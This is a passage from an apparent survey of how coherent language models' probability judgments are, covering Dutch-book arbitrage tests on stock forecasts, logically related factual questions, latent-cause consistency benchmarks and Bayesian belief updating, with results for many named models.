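This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent list. If the bettor knew the real probabilities, the best bet would put the whole stake on the event whose price was furthest from its real probability. No bet can guarantee more than the expected profit of that best bet, whichever coherent probabilities are real, so the guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance to the nearest coherent list. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that the two are equal.

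In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| z is from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy one third of a unit |
| z is from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy one third of a unit |
| z is from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell one third of a unit |

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but add up to 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.2611 for the first two bets and receives 0.2722 for the third. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel, leaving a profit of 0.0111. Changing each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 would remove the contradiction.

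The three probabilities match 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt contained 60 past returns, so the model was probably counting how many fell in each range. It seems to have counted 47 between −1 and 1 when it took the two halves separately, and 49 when it took them together.

### Differences between models

The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the forecasts coherent would require changing at least one answer by about 0.2 percentage points on average for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit was too large to come from rounding to four decimal places, which can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

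The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216. One reason is that next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. A forecaster who knew nothing about a stock and assumed its returns followed a standard bell curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events. The models therefore had little room to differ in accuracy, though they could still differ widely in coherence.

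The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. Part of this follows from the domination theorem. A list whose arbitrage profit is 0.1994 has a coherent alternative with a total Brier penalty at least 0.1994² = 0.040 lower, whatever the stock does. This reduction is at least 0.003 per event, a noticeable share of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models.

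Memorization may also contribute, because several of the models were trained on data from after the test dates, which could have included the actual returns. Memorizing the returns would improve both accuracy and coherence, since a model could then assign 100% to every event that happened and 0% to the rest.

### What makes the forecasts less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar tested different prompts on GPT-OSS-120B. They first asked it about two stocks at once. Adding 16 questions about both returns together, such as whether both stocks would fall by more than one standard deviation, raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the average arbitrage profit against the model in the original test.

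Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about stock A and four about both stocks. In linked sets, the joint questions paired one range for stock A with every possible range for stock B, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range for A. In dispersed sets, the joint questions covered different ranges for A, so their probabilities did not have to add up to any such total. The arbitrage profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets, and the difference was 0.0021 in a similar test that used two days instead of two stocks. Sets with closer logical relations between questions therefore revealed more incoherence.

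Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising the arbitrage profit about tenfold. The researchers added a short note from the user to every question. Most of the notes, including one about having had coffee and one about a phone battery at 70%, made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest increases came from a note saying the user felt optimistic and one saying the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

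The gut feeling is a special case because the user expresses it about every event, including events that can't happen together. A model that gives any weight to the user's opinion will move its probabilities for both an event and its opposite toward 70%, so they will add up to more than 100%. The coffee and the phone battery give the model no such reason to change its forecast.

Relevant information could also make the forecasts less coherent. Naming the company raised the arbitrage profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it much more. Supplying the number of past returns in each range lowered the profit, which fits the idea that some contradictions were counting errors. But the profit rose sharply when the researchers told the model to count the returns itself and then adjust the results using its judgment. The forecasts won't stay coherent if the model makes a different adjustment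 in every session, even if it counts perfectly.

The researchers also asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years in the future. The average arbitrage profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the profit for next-day forecasts, but they did not increase steadily as the forecast date moved further away. These prompts also told the model to assume that the company would still be listed, so the extra incoherence may come from the more complicated wording.

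Averaging repeated answers helped only a little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so there was little random variation to remove.

### Asking related questions together

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, the arbitrage profit available against its forecasts fell almost to zero, and rounding could explain most of what remained. Asking about an event and its opposite together also made the forecasts more coherent. Pairing events with weaker logical connections made them less coherent, so asking several questions at once doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

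Filbry and colleagues found a similar effect with questions about politics, technology and business. When they put related questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of the 30 sets, and Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model, in only one. Some of these sets were easy to keep consistent because they listed thresholds in increasing order, such as 70% and then 75% of Donbass, so the model only had to avoid raising its probability from one question to the next. Andrews and Sarkar put their 14 questions in random order, which makes their result more convincing.

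These results suggest that the models can apply basic rules of probability but usually don't when they see only one question. A model asked about rain could also estimate the chance of dry weather and check that the two add up to 100%. Fluri and colleagues tried to encourage this kind of check by telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the Bayes' rule results did not improve.

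Coherence within one conversation may require only simple arithmetic. Once a model has written 0.4000 and 0.3833, it can add them to get 0.7833 for the combined range. This shows that it can keep a list consistent, but not that it uses the same probabilities to answer questions in other conversations. Filbry and colleagues attribute contradictions between conversations to the lack of a persistent shared representation. The model may instead have such a representation but use it differently depending on the question.

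The difference in results between joint and separate questions is also consistent with the pretraining loss, which scores related statements together only when they occur in the same document. But the models in these studies had gone through post-training, and many reason before answering, so we can't isolate the effect of the pretraining loss from these results.

The stock results may not apply to other subjects. A model can answer all 14 questions by counting the same 60 returns, which keeps its answers coherent if it counts correctly, but it can't do this for an election or a war. The prompt experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in earlier trials. Other models might respond differently to the prompt changes, and the ranking of the 15 models might change with another prompt.

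None of these studies measured how closely its questions resembled the models' training text. Paleka and colleagues removed strange combinations of events, but a question can seem relevant and still be rare in the text. Forecasts can also be incoherent on familiar subjects, as those about Donbass and Taiwan show. Researchers would need to test a base model on related questions and count how often similar ones appear in its training text to find out whether coherence declines on off-distribution queries.

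## Model judgments about logically related facts

Many questions already have a fixed answer, or one that anyone can calculate from the prompt. For these, researchers can compare a model's probabilities with each other, and often with the truth, without waiting for events to happen.

### Errors like those people make

An early test borrowed its method from psychology. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. These were still forecasts, but later researchers applied similar tests to questions of fact. The models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) gave separate probabilities for A, for B and for combinations such as "A or B" and "B but not A". Any coherent set of answers satisfies

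- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Like people's answers to such questions, the models' answers came out near zero on the first formula and above zero on the second. Zhu and Griffiths tested eight formulas of this kind and found that the average's distance from zero depended on the balance of plus and minus terms. One extra plus term raised the average above zero, and two raised it further. Larger models had averages closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

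A theory called the Bayesian Sampler explains this pattern in people. Someone who has to judge a probability imagines N cases and counts how many contain the event. A few cases are weak evidence, so the person then moves the result toward 50%. The average answer is

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

where θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the pull toward 50%. With N = 8 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50% become 34%, 26% and 50%. The second formula then gives 34 + 26 − 50 = 10 points instead of zero. The theory shrinks every probability by a fifth and adds ten points, and the added points cancel only if there are as many minus terms as plus terms. An event and its opposite still add up to 100%, since 30% and 70% become 34% and 66%.

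Zhu and Griffiths suggest that next-token training produces the same behavior, because predicting a text can amount to inferring the hidden process that generated it. The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most when they are near 50%, and the models' answers did. But this is an argument by analogy, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits the answers about equally well. A model that always answered 50% would also be 50 points above zero on the second formula. Post-training may also have shaped the GPT models' answers.

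Newer models don't all share the human pattern. *Beyond Calibration* reports a test on 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. In separate prompts, a model judged whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but token probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, missed that total by 29 points on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model favored "no" on both questions. When it stated its probabilities as numbers, the average error was 12 points, and it favored "yes" on both questions far more often than "no" on both.

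The Bayesian Sampler predicts neither of these errors, because it implies that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average. It also predicts that the probabilities of three exhaustive labels will add up to more than 100%, but Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels added up to 71%. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, followed the human pattern, with a total of 114%. On negations, it missed 100% by only 6 points.

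A model may also contain better probabilities than those in its answers. Zhu and Yan (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, trained a second network on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. They built in the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the stated ones and close to the true ones. The accuracy is the more interesting result, because the training partly guaranteed the coherence.

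### Questions with two steps

To answer "In which city was the director of *Fight Club* born?", a model must identify David Fincher and know his birthplace. If the question names Fincher, the model needs only the second fact, so it should usually be at least as confident in its answer as it was without the name. The multiplication rule also suggests that its confidence in its answer to the original question should equal its confidence that Fincher is the director multiplied by its confidence in his birthplace.

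Matta and colleagues tested both relations on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with two-step questions from MuSiQue. They measured the model's confidence by sampling 16 answers to each question, by asking it for a number, and by reading the token probability of "True".

The sampled confidence differed from the product by 26 percentage points on average, and the token probabilities by 27. On 31% of the questions, the sampled confidence was lower for the easier question than for the full one. Stated confidence looked much more coherent, with an average difference of 6 points and reversals on only 4.9% of questions. But the model nearly always stated a confidence close to 100%, and the product of two such values is also close to 100%, regardless of what the model knows. This is also why its stated confidences in rival answers added up to far more than 100%.

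The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence, partly because sixteen samples leave plenty of room for chance. If a model's true frequency were 80% on both questions, the easier one would score lower about 41% of the time. The rule also has exceptions, because a model can give the right city based on the wrong director. Suppose it gives Fincher a 50% chance of being the director and another man 50%, is 60% confident that Fincher was born in Denver, and is certain that the other man was. Its confidence in Denver should then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80% on the full question and 60% when the question names Fincher. The test counts this as a violation, although the probabilities are coherent.

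Even so, an average difference of 26 points is hard to attribute entirely to chance, since a percentage based on 16 answers has a standard error of at most 12.5 points.

Smaller tests on other models gave reversal rates of 14% to 40%, with no clear trend by size. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step reduced its average difference from the product from 24 points to 14. In the one comparison that isolated reinforcement learning, the difference grew by 15%.

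### Coherence from extreme confidence

A model that is almost always certain can pass most coherence tests by settling on one version of the facts, even a false one. Its small errors also tend to be hard to notice because its answers are near 0% or 100%. For example, if it gives 1% to a statement and 98% to its negation, the total is only one point short of 100%. When such a model contradicts itself, the error is usually large, because it is nearly certain of both a statement and its opposite. Most of its coherence errors will be close to zero and a few will be close to the maximum, so the median error can hide these contradictions.

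Dragonevskiy measured the arbitrage profit available against four small instruction-tuned models. The statements covered capitals, people's ages, mountain heights, river lengths and fictional objects. Tests within a single question format checked negations, paraphrases, conjunctions and transitivity. Another test compared answers to the same statement in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Answers that differ by 50 percentage points between the formats give a profit of 0.25, and the largest possible profit is 0.5.

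| Arbitrage profit | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one format, median | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Between formats, average | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Statements with a profit above 0.25 between formats | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to end the project if the median profit within one format was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. The other results are exploratory because they come from a search for effects that the median did not show. Negations were one exception, with a median profit against the smallest model of 0.472 in the Russian format and 0.165 in the English one.

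The 7-billion-parameter model contradicted itself mostly on mountain heights and river lengths, where the median profit on negations and paraphrases was 0.428 and 0.482, compared with almost zero for capitals and ages. A bettor could make a profit of 0.48 if the model gave 98% to both "the Volga is longer than the Danube" and its negation. The model was probably unsure about these comparisons, but it gave confident answers that changed with the question instead of answers near 50%.

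To check this explanation, Dragonevskiy calculated how far each answer was from a coin flip, on a scale where 50% scores 0 and complete certainty scores 1. The 7B model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. Even at the tenth percentile, its scores were 0.70 to 0.94, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 95% or 5%. The 1.5B model typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Part of the apparent gain in coherence with size is therefore a gain in confidence. SmolLM3 showed a more sensible pattern, with much more confidence about real things than fictional ones.

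We would expect the gaps between formats if the two-author theorem applied to real text, but they don't test the theorem. The two formats differ in language as well as wording, and the models may have learned different things in Russian and English. Reading the answers was also error-prone. Dragonevskiy dropped a third format, a numbered choice, because its answers barely correlated with the others and could flip when an irrelevant sentence came first.

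Near-certainty about one answer helps coherence only if the model is also nearly certain, in the right direction, when it answers the related question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Jev's average error on negations fell from 14 points where it was least sure to 2 points where it was most sure, but Qwen's token probabilities were about equally incoherent at every level of confidence. Qwen could give a label almost no chance of applying and still give well under 100% to the statement that it did not apply.

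A model can also be coherent because it ignores the question. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, ran 12,000 coherence tests on 21 models that, like Jev, return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The models passed 56.5% to 83.9% of the tests, with a tolerance of five percentage points. A program that divided the probability equally among the listed answers passed 89.4%, although its accuracy was only 39.8%. Like a forecaster who always answers 50%, it passes every negation test, and these were the hardest tests for the real models. It fails some other tests because its probabilities depend on how many options are listed. It gives each of three options one third, but if two are merged, it gives the merged option one half instead of two thirds.

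A good test of coherence therefore needs questions whose correct probabilities are well away from 0% and 100%, and a way to check whether the answers are also accurate.

### A hidden cause

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, designed a test that meets both conditions. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from its past record. For the prediction X that the plant will close, the law of total probability requires

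P(X) = P(careful) × P(X if careful) + P(careless) × P(X if careless)

where "careful" and "careless" refer to one of the sources, the *Vigoum Gazette*. The *Gazette* reports that the plant will stay open, so a closure is less likely if the paper is careful. The prompt supplies enough numbers to calculate each part exactly:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The model answers a separate prompt for each of the five probabilities. Potash then compares the model's direct answer for X with the answer implied by the other four, measuring the difference in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. If the direct answer were 35% and the other four implied 30.7%, the gap would be about 0.2.

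The other items involve machine faults, tables of counts, and claims with several parts. Potash built the multi-part claims from HoVer, a set of claims that require several facts to verify, and replaced the real names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. Most items came in two versions, one that gave every probability as a number and one that used words such as "usually". The correct probabilities for the outcome and the hidden cause were all between 10% and 90%, which keeps models from being coherent merely because they are extremely confident.

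A gap can arise because the model's answers vary with the wording, or because its judgments really conflict. To separate these, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the gaps are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, they average zero and the problem is instability. If all three are +0.3, rewording doesn't help. A three-wording average still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that:

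(persistent gap)² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − (noise variance) / 3

Seven models each answered 1,590 prompts:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 |
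| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 |

The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but Gemini's gaps were more likely to persist when the wording changed. GLM's mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers should help. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently wrong on a few, and the measure of persistent gaps gives large gaps extra weight. These estimates come from only 57 items, so the intervals are wide.

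Simpler rules gave the models little trouble. When they judged each possible hidden cause in a separate prompt, the probabilities typically added up to within two points of 100%. The gaps also depended heavily on the type of item:

| Item | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine fault, in numbers | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Machine fault, in words | 0.044 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
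| News sources, in numbers | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| News sources, in words | 0.152 | 0.261 | 0.382 |
| Claim with several parts, in numbers | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Claim with several parts, in words | 0.164 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

When the prompt supplied every number, the gaps nearly vanished on the simpler items because the model could calculate each answer. The stock-return forecasts were similar, since models could count past returns. But supplying the numbers wasn't enough for claims with several parts, at least for the weaker models. Most models handled the machine faults well in both versions, so vague words weren't the main difficulty.

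Comparing a model's answers can also expose calculation errors. One item described batteries from two production lines, and technicians had used slow charging more often on one line than on the other. When asked how likely a random battery was to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, DeepSeek answered 67.35%. That is the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly, and it does not adjust for the difference between the lines. DeepSeek's answers to the component questions were all correct and implied the right figure, 60.5%.

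On claims with several parts, Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give higher direct answers than their other answers implied, as people do when they overestimate the chance that several things are all true. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its other answers implied, and this difference between models is further evidence against a single human-like bias shared by all language models.

Direct answers had larger errors when the gap was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 within each model. Answers with gaps above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as answers with gaps below 0.1. Some of this is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answer was usually less accurate than its combined estimate, while the reverse was true for Haiku and DeepSeek.

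More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used only 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question within each model. The wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce smaller gaps.

### Success and failure

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) described 60 everyday situations without giving numbers, such as a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. In separate prompts, 16 models estimated the probability that the student would pass and the probability that the student would not. For 14 models, the two probabilities added up to between 104% and 117% on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they added up to 95% and 92%. When a situation included the relevant probability,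 such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it correctly and the average discrepancy was zero.

Cho and Koshiyama add a model's estimates for success and failure, and call a total above 100% optimism and a total below it pessimism. The total alone can't support these labels, because swapping the two estimates doesn't change it. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, gave more than 50% on average to both good and bad outcomes, which looks more like a tendency to overestimate whatever the question mentions.

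They also tested two other relations on five models. The models violated the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" can't be more likely than A, in 0% to 10% of cases. As in the forecasting tests, this rule is easy to pass. The dose-response test checks whether a probability keeps moving in one direction as evidence accumulates. For example, the chance of passing an exam should rise with hours of study. The models reversed direction in 28% to 33% of cases in English. Three of them took the test in ten languages and reversed direction in 26% to 47% of cases.

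These reversals show poor judgment about what the evidence means, but they don't expose the model to a Dutch book. The probabilities are conditional on different evidence, and the probability axioms don't require a student who studies for ten hours to have a better chance than one who studies for five. Cho and Koshiyama nevertheless treat the reversals as violations of the axioms.

Cho and Koshiyama asked 11 base models and their post-trained versions the success-and-failure questions. The base models' average totals ranged from 66% to 116%, so pretraining alone had not made these stated probabilities coherent. Post-training lowered the total in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. These changes brought some totals closer to 100% and moved others further away. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, and the two largest Llama base models gave usable answers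 only about 60% of the time. Totals above and below 100% can also cancel in an average, so an average near 100% doesn't show that a model answered each pair coherently.

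## How models revise probabilities as evidence arrives

A forecaster's probabilities can be coherent today and coherent tomorrow, and still change in a way that a bettor can exploit. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40% of the time. Each coin starts with a probability of 50%, so the probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule gives

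P(A given heads) = P(A) × P(heads given A) / P(heads) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 67%

If it lands tails, the same calculation gives (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 25%. Before the flip, these are conditional probabilities that follow from the forecaster's other probabilities. When Bayes' rule is used for revision, the forecaster should adopt 67% as the new probability of A after seeing heads.

### The bet against other revisions

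The usual argument for this rule, which the philosopher David Lewis devised, is another Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster always moves to 80% after heads instead of 67%. Before the flip, a bettor buys two tickets from the forecaster at the current prices:

- One pays a dollar if the coin is A, and the forecaster refunds it if the coin lands tails. It costs 66.7 cents.
- The other pays 13.3 cents if the coin lands tails. It costs 5.3 cents.

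The bettor makes 8 cents whichever way the coin lands. If it lands heads, the bettor sells the first ticket back at the new price of 80 cents, gaining 13.3 cents, and loses the 5.3 cents spent on the second. If it lands tails, the bettor gets a refund on the first ticket and gains 8 cents on the second.

The bettor has to know in advance how the forecaster will react. This is less of a problem with a language model than with a person, because anyone can run the model on one prompt that reports heads and another that reports tails.

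Bayes' rule also implies the martingale property, which is that today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. In the example, 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%. So a forecaster who expects their probability to rise should raise it now. The expected-evidence check that Paleka and colleagues ran on forecasts uses the same equation with hypothetical evidence.

The martingale property is weaker than Bayes' rule. A forecaster who moves to 75% after heads and 12.5% after tails also averages 50%, but overreacts to both results. A martingale test can therefore show that a model isn't following Bayes' rule, but not that it is.

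### What text prediction should teach

A simple example is a corpus in which every document records a long series of flips of one coin. Half the documents use coin A, which lands heads 80% of the time, and half use coin B, which lands heads 40% of the time. Among documents that begin with tails, 25% use coin A, so the second flip lands heads 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 50% of the time. Because the log loss is strictly proper, a model can reach the lowest expected loss only by predicting 50% there, which is the probability given by Bayes' rule. A model that ignores the earlier flips and always predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.673 nats per flip. A model that uses them to identify the coin eventually reduces this to 0.587.

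Here the evidence and the prediction are in the same document, so the pretraining loss directly scores how the model revises its probabilities. Pretraining could therefore more plausibly teach Bayesian revision than agreement between the probabilities a model gives in separate prompts.

A model can predict as a Bayesian would without an explicit list of hypotheses. De Finetti proved that if the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability, the predictions match those of a Bayesian with some prior over hypotheses (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*). Networks can learn to predict this way in controlled settings, but Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, describes evidence that some learned to match the ideal Bayesian predictor and then, with further training, went back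 to memorizing their training data.

Unlike a series of coin flips, a document can change subject or quote a new speaker, so a good predictor of text should allow for the possibility that a pattern will stop.

### Predictions that drift

Falck and colleagues illustrate their test with a clinical trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest one at a time. The order of the patients is arbitrary, so before the model has filled in any results, it should give patient 51 and patient 100 the same chance of recovery. If the predicted chance drifts as the model adds invented results, the model is changing its prediction without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

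They tested six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, they showed a model 50 simulated coin flips, had it generate 25 or 100 more, and repeated this many times. They compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian predictor. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more common over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

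Some of the failures over longer series may come from occasional slips. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore put more weight on short series. They also found that uncertainty about the coin shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 as the number of observed flips increased, which slips don't explain.

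Failing this test doesn't expose a model to a Dutch book on the text itself. The chain rule guarantees that the model's current probability for the hundredth flip equals the expected value of its later probabilities for that same flip. The test compares probabilities for different flips, and a model that fails it predicts as though the coin might change. This contradicts the setup of the experiment, but not the probability axioms. The error is still serious for someone using the model to fill in a clinical trial.

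Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* that models are Bayesian on average over the possible orders of the evidence. This is only a partial defense, because a user normally presents the evidence in one order.

### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test from coin flips to multiple-choice questions. They prompted a model to list 100 answers to one question, one letter per line, drawing each letter independently from the model's probabilities for the options. At each line, they recorded the token probabilities of the options. They repeated the process and averaged the probabilities at each position in the list. For a model with the martingale property, these averages would be the same at every position.

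In Llama 3.1 8B, the averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period of a simulation, and suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it can't access immediately. They found two ways to reduce the drift. One was to start the list with a few seed answers, which the model had given when asked the question in the ordinary way. The other was to fine-tune the model on a self-consistency loss,

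H(later, earlier) = −Σ later(a) × log earlier(a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a, and "earlier" and "later" are the model's average probabilities at two of the next six positions in the list. Training treats the later probabilities as a fixed target and moves the earlier ones toward them. This greatly reduced the drift in both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and the improvement carried over to two sets of questions that the researchers hadn't used for training.

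The results for Llama on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, cast doubt on the idea that the settled probabilities are the model's real belief:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78% | 10.7 points |
| List without seeds | 50% | 12.7 points |
| List with five seeds | 78% | 19.7 points |
| Fine-tuned, with five seeds | 77% | 6.7 points |

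Without seeds, the answers converged to one much less accurate than the model's ordinary answer. Seeds restored the accuracy, perhaps because they showed the model its ordinary answers. Fine-tuning improved calibration here, but not in every comparison. The self-consistency loss contains no information about which answers are correct.

The task also involves no learning. The model's own answers contain no new information about the question, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore them, so ideally the model's probabilities would not change. Kim and colleagues show that training can make a model's probabilities steadier, but a model that never revised its probabilities, even when given new evidence, would pass the same test.

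### The size of an update

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models move the right way when a prompt does contain evidence. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favorite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The researchers read three kinds of token probability, each in a separate run:

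- The prior is the probability of an author's name without the evidence.
- The likelihood is the probability of the evidence after the text has named that author.
- The posterior is the probability of the author's name after the evidence.

For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they then calculated

expected update = log [ P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂) ]
observed update = log [ P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

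Under Bayes' rule, the two updates are equal. In the coin example, heads is twice as likely with coin A, so it should double the odds of A, and both updates should be log 2. The chain rule doesn't guarantee this equality for a language model, because a text that names the author first is a different string from one that gives the evidence first.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates. Imran and colleagues calculated it from 6,460 comparisons in ten categories. All the models were base models, so post-training can't explain the results.

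| Model | Parameters | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rose with scores on four of six benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science and difficult mathematics. Its relationships with the other two benchmarks and its trend over the course of training in the Pythia models were positive but not statistically significant. These results are some of the better evidence that larger pretrained models revise their token probabilities more coherently, though even the best model's probabilities moved in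 the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

The slope shows how much the observed update increased, on average, for each unit of expected update. It should be 1, but was below 0.5 for every model in the table. A correlation can't detect that updates are too small. Suppose a model always changes its log-odds by half the right amount. With the two coins, it would move to 59% after heads instead of 67%, and to 37% after tails instead of 25%. Its correlation would be 1. It would also nearly pass a martingale test, because 0.6 × 59% + 0.4 × 37% is very close to 50%. Yet a bettor could profit from the difference between 59% and 67%.

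The slopes are low partly because of random error, not only because the models update too little. A regression slope equals the correlation between the observed and expected updates multiplied by the ratio of their spreads, and random error lowers the correlation. For the Qwen model, the spread of the observed updates was about 65% of the spread of the expected ones, so its updates were closer to the right size than its slope of 0.48 suggests. Imran and colleagues found that slopes were lower when the evidence was an unlikely piece of text, so the unusual phrases in their data may also be partly responsible. In addition, token probabilities measure what people tend to write after "My favourite author is", which is only a rough guide to what a model would conclude about the speaker.

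### Updating with and without reasoning

Imran and colleagues tested models that had to revise their probabilities without writing anything down. Filbry and colleagues compared models with and without written reasoning. Their Dutch-book tests used forecasts made at a single time and covered opposites, thresholds, and two wordings of the same question. The wording test produced some of the plainest contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance that a conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B both gave 20% for the first wording and 10% for the second.

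The researchers used two tasks to test how models revise probabilities within one conversation, because the forecasts were more coherent there. In the first, Twenty Questions, a model had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The model estimated how likely each answer was for each animal, and the researchers combined these estimates using Bayes' rule and compared the result with the model's direct judgment. In the second, ProteinWorld, models had to identify an invented protein from laboratory measurements. The prompt supplied the prior and all the relevant distributions, so there was a correct posterior.

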